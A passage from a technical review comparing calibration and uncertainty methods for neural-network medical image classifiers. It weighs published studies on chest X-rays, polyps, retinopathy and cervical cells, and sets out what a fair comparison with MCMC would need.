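The test accuracies differ by about one percentage point, or two to three slices. The validation slices came from the same patients as the training slices, so the standard network's 98.8% validation accuracy probably reflects some recognition of individual patients, as in the brain scan datasets with data leakage that Yagis and colleagues studied. The variational network's accuracy fell less from validation to test, and it seems to have memorised less. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the network becomes less confident on unfamiliar images, although Bargagna and colleagues treat the smaller drop as better detection of out-of-distribution images.

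The study reports no ECE, NLL or Brier score, but it does report the share of 100 sampled networks that agreed on the chosen class. This averaged 89% for correct predictions and 75% for wrong ones, or 86% overall. Accuracy was 78%, so a doctor who read agreement as the probability of being right would be overconfident by 8 points. However, agreement can be higher than the averaged probability. If all 100 networks gave the same class a probability of 60%, agreement would be 100%. Nine test patients are also too few to establish an 8-point gap. With the illustrative within-patient correlation of 0.5 used earlier, their 210 slices are equivalent to about 17 independent images, and the standard error of the accuracy is about 10 points.

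Variational inference can also fail on a large network. Nolde and Lasowski (2021), in *Comparing a deterministic and a Bayesian classification neural network for chest diseases*, trained a standard 121-layer network and a variational version of it on 98,656 chest X-rays. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.834 for the standard network and 0.658 for the variational one. Nolde and Lasowski did not measure calibration, but on most test images the variational network gave all 14 diseases probabilities between 60% and 80%. Most of the labels were negative, so these probabilities were far too high. The loss function may be partly responsible, because it penalised missed diseases more heavily than false alarms. Nolde and Lasowski also suspect that the weights started with too much variance. The result shows that large variational networks are hard to train, but it is weak evidence about averaging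 over an accurately sampled posterior.

*Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that Monte Carlo dropout was also poorly calibrated on chest X-rays, while a deep ensemble had an ECE of 0.073.

### Polyps from two groups of hospitals

In *Evaluating Confidence Calibration in Endoscopic Diagnosis Models*, Dehghani, Thijssen and colleagues (2024) compared variational inference, temperature scaling and the last-layer Laplace approximation, which Mohan and Scaife also tested on galaxies. The task was to classify bowel polyps as benign or pre-malignant. They used two Dutch collections, CRP with 2,777 training images and 757 test images, and POLAR with 2,115 training images and 708 test images.

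| Method | CRP: AUC | ECE | Brier | POLAR: AUC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.87 | 0.109 | 0.136 | 0.78 | 0.104 | 0.169 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.87 | 0.102 | 0.134 | 0.78 | 0.098 | 0.167 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.87 | 0.092 | 0.132 | 0.78 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Variational inference | 0.83 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.76 | 0.077 | 0.107 |

Variational inference had the best ECE and Brier score on both collections, but a somewhat lower AUC. On CRP it roughly halved the single network's ECE. The smaller differences in ECE mean little, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier with 80% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.04 with ten equal bins on test sets of this size.

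Temperature scaling may have done poorly because it cannot correct for the wrong class proportions. Only 17% of the POLAR polyps were benign. If the test images had the same mix, giving every polyp an 83% probability of being pre-malignant would produce a Brier score of 0.142, better than the single network's score before or after scaling. Dehghani and colleagues oversampled the rarer class during training, which tends to make a network treat the two classes as equally common. A single temperature can only move probabilities towards or away from 50%. Platt scaling can also shift them all towards one class, which could correct for the true proportions.

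When Dehghani and colleagues trained on CRP and tested on POLAR, the ECE was 0.152 for variational inference, 0.116 for Laplace and 0.101 for temperature scaling. They conclude that variational inference generalises less well between datasets, but the evidence is weak. Variational inference had a better Brier score than temperature scaling in the same test (0.177 against 0.206). For the opposite direction, from POLAR to CRP, the published variational results are identical to the single network's results on POLAR itself, which looks like a copying error.

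The single network's two cross-dataset entries also seem to be swapped, because the reported AUC changes after temperature scaling, which is impossible with two classes. If they are swapped back, scaling improved the ECE from 0.119 to 0.101 in one direction and worsened it from 0.087 to 0.092 in the other.

### A calibration loss and two temperatures

Xu and colleagues tried to improve variational inference by adding a loss term that penalises wrong predictions made with more than 90% confidence and correct predictions made with less. After training, they apply one temperature to confident predictions and another to doubtful ones. They choose both temperatures to bring the relation between confidence and entropy close to a target curve, rather than to minimise the NLL.

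| Task | Training images | ECE with the new loss | ECE after two temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 39,580 | 0.56% | 1.00% |
| Skin lesions | 5,973 | 9.25% | 7.54% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 2,929 | 8.62% | 8.55% |
| Diabetic retinopathy, half the data | about 1,460 | 7.84% | 6.28% |
| Diabetic retinopathy, a quarter | about 730 | 9.52% | 7.85% |

On pneumonia, the two temperatures nearly doubled the ECE, while ordinary temperature scaling lowered it to 0.39%. This can happen because the target curve does not depend on how often the confident predictions are right. If predictions with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, raising their confidence to 98% makes them overconfident. Xu and colleagues accept the higher ECE because they optimise a different measure, but ordinary scaling is the better choice here for a clinic that wants to read the output as a probability.

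The very low ECE on pneumonia may also be misleading. The three classes (pneumonia, COVID-19 and healthy) came from different public collections, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of the source on the results. A network could be accurate and well calibrated by detecting which collection an image came from, without having learned much about the lungs.

The retinopathy results are more relevant to small datasets. With a quarter of the data, the new loss raised accuracy from 70% to 76%, but Xu and colleagues give no ECE for the variational network without the new loss or for a standard network. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the loss improved calibration as measured by ECE. The test set had 367 images, so with ten equal bins, roughly 5 percentage points of each reported ECE could be sampling noise.

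### Referring the uncertain cases

A clinic may care less about the exact probabilities than about whether the doubtful cases reach a doctor. A referral curve tests this directly. It plots accuracy on the remaining test images after the most uncertain 10%, 20%, 30% and so on are referred. The curve rises if the uncertainty identifies the errors, whereas random referral gives a flat line on average.

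The curve depends only on the order of the cases, so a badly calibrated network can have an excellent curve. Suppose two networks each classify 100 scans into two classes and get 85 right.

| Network | Confidence | Scans | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% | 50 | 50 |
| A | 99% | 30 | 24 |
| A | 95% | 20 | 11 |
| B | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| B | 80% | 50 | 40 |

Network B is perfectly calibrated, while A has an ECE of 0.14. Yet if the clinic refers the half of the scans on which each network is least confident, A makes no mistakes on the remaining 50 and B makes five. The clinic needs to set A's threshold by rank, because a rule to refer everything below 90% confidence would refer none of A's scans and miss all 15 errors.

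Dividing A's logits by 3 would lower its three confidence levels to 91%, 82% and 73% and its ECE to 0.09. The referral curve would stay the same, because with two classes temperature scaling never changes how the cases rank by confidence. MCMC or an ensemble could improve the curve because they can change that ranking.

Albzour and Lam found this contrast in real data. They trained two networks on 917 images of cells from cervical smears and compared the better one with the average of both, after temperature scaling. Averaging cut the area under the risk-coverage curve (error rate against the share of cases kept) from 0.0045 to 0.0022, and lowered it in all five folds. When images were ranked by confidence, the single network classified 18% of them before its first mistake, compared with 73% for the average, though this comparison is fragile because each figure depends on one confident error.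 But averaging also raised the ECE from 0.025 to 0.034.

### Retinopathy in another country and at another stage

The largest medical test of referral is *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, by Band, Rudner and colleagues (2021). They compared Monte Carlo dropout, several variational methods and ensembles with a standard network, mainly on referral, with ECE as a supplementary measure. For the country-shift task, they trained on 35,126 retinal photographs from the United States, far more than a small clinic has, and tested on 42,670 others from the same source and 2,929 from India. Each column below gives accuracy or AUC for the cases that were not referred.

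| Method | US accuracy, none referred | US accuracy, half referred | India accuracy, none | India accuracy, half | India AUC, none | India AUC, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% | 55.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 65.3% |
| Variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 91.4% | 93.0% |
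| Deep ensemble of 3 | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 94.2% | 67.4% |

On American images, referral worked well for all four methods. On Indian images, referring half the cases improved the standard network's accuracy by little more than a percentage point, and referring 70% lowered it to 85.4%, slightly below what random referral would give. The AUC fell sharply because the remaining errors were confident. A diseased eye given a 1% probability of disease ranks below most healthy eyes. The AUC before referral did not reveal this problem, since it was higher on the Indian images than on the American ones.

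Basic variational inference was the least accurate of the four methods in both countries, but its uncertainty was by far the most useful on the Indian cases predicted with the most confidence. For the severity-shift task, Band and colleagues trained on 33,545 images with no severe disease and tested on 3,524 with severe or very advanced disease. Every test case was positive, so accuracy is the share of cases detected. Dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of the images, while the standard network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. Most variational methods did worse than the standard network, and basic variational inference missed many severe cases with low uncertainty. A method that works well on images from a new country may therefore work badly on a new stage of disease, so a single shifted test set can't establish which method is safest.

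### What a fair comparison needs

A convincing test of MCMC would compare it with a temperature-scaled single network and a deep ensemble, using the same network design, patients and labels for all three. *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty* (Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya, 2022) compares variational inference with recalibration on small tabular datasets, and notes that the recalibrated networks had about 20% more data because of their calibration set. With 200 images, the fairest design would let MCMC either train on the calibration labels or use them to tune its prior. Researchers should also report the averaged predictions of MCMC and of the ensemble after temperature scaling. Adjusting a single temperature can't produce any advantage that remains in NLL, the Brier score or the referral curve.

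A fair comparison needs equal tuning as much as equal data. Nolde and Lasowski started from a proven recipe for the standard network but had to search for workable settings for the variational one, which favours the standard network. Researchers create the opposite bias when they tune the sampler's prior carefully but leave the baseline's weight decay at its default. They should try the same number of settings for each method and use the same score to choose among those settings.

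Computation is harder to equalise because it has to be matched in both training and prediction. In the radio-galaxy study, HMC took as much GPU time as about 500 runs of variational inference. For a fair comparison, that much time could go to training more ensemble members or searching more widely for good settings. At prediction time, an average of 200 sampled networks should be compared with an ensemble that uses a similar number of passes, or both should use enough passes that adding more would not change the results. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) found that giving dropout many more passes than a rival method could produce a tie or reverse the ranking.

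On small test sets, the signed calibration error of Seligmann and colleagues would be a useful addition to ECE. It keeps the sign of each bin's gap:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b) = \text{overall accuracy} - \text{average confidence}$$

Positive and negative errors in different bins cancel, so noise within the bins no longer inflates the score. A negative score indicates overconfidence. The score can miss miscalibration in a network that is overconfident on some cases and underconfident on others. Seligmann and colleagues found that this seldom mattered in their experiments, because most networks were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all predictions.

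The comparison should also include patients from a second hospital, first with the temperature from the original hospital and then with one fitted on a few local labels. The blood-cell results suggest that these labels might improve every method by more than the methods differ from one another. If they do, the clinic should label local scans before it considers a sampler.
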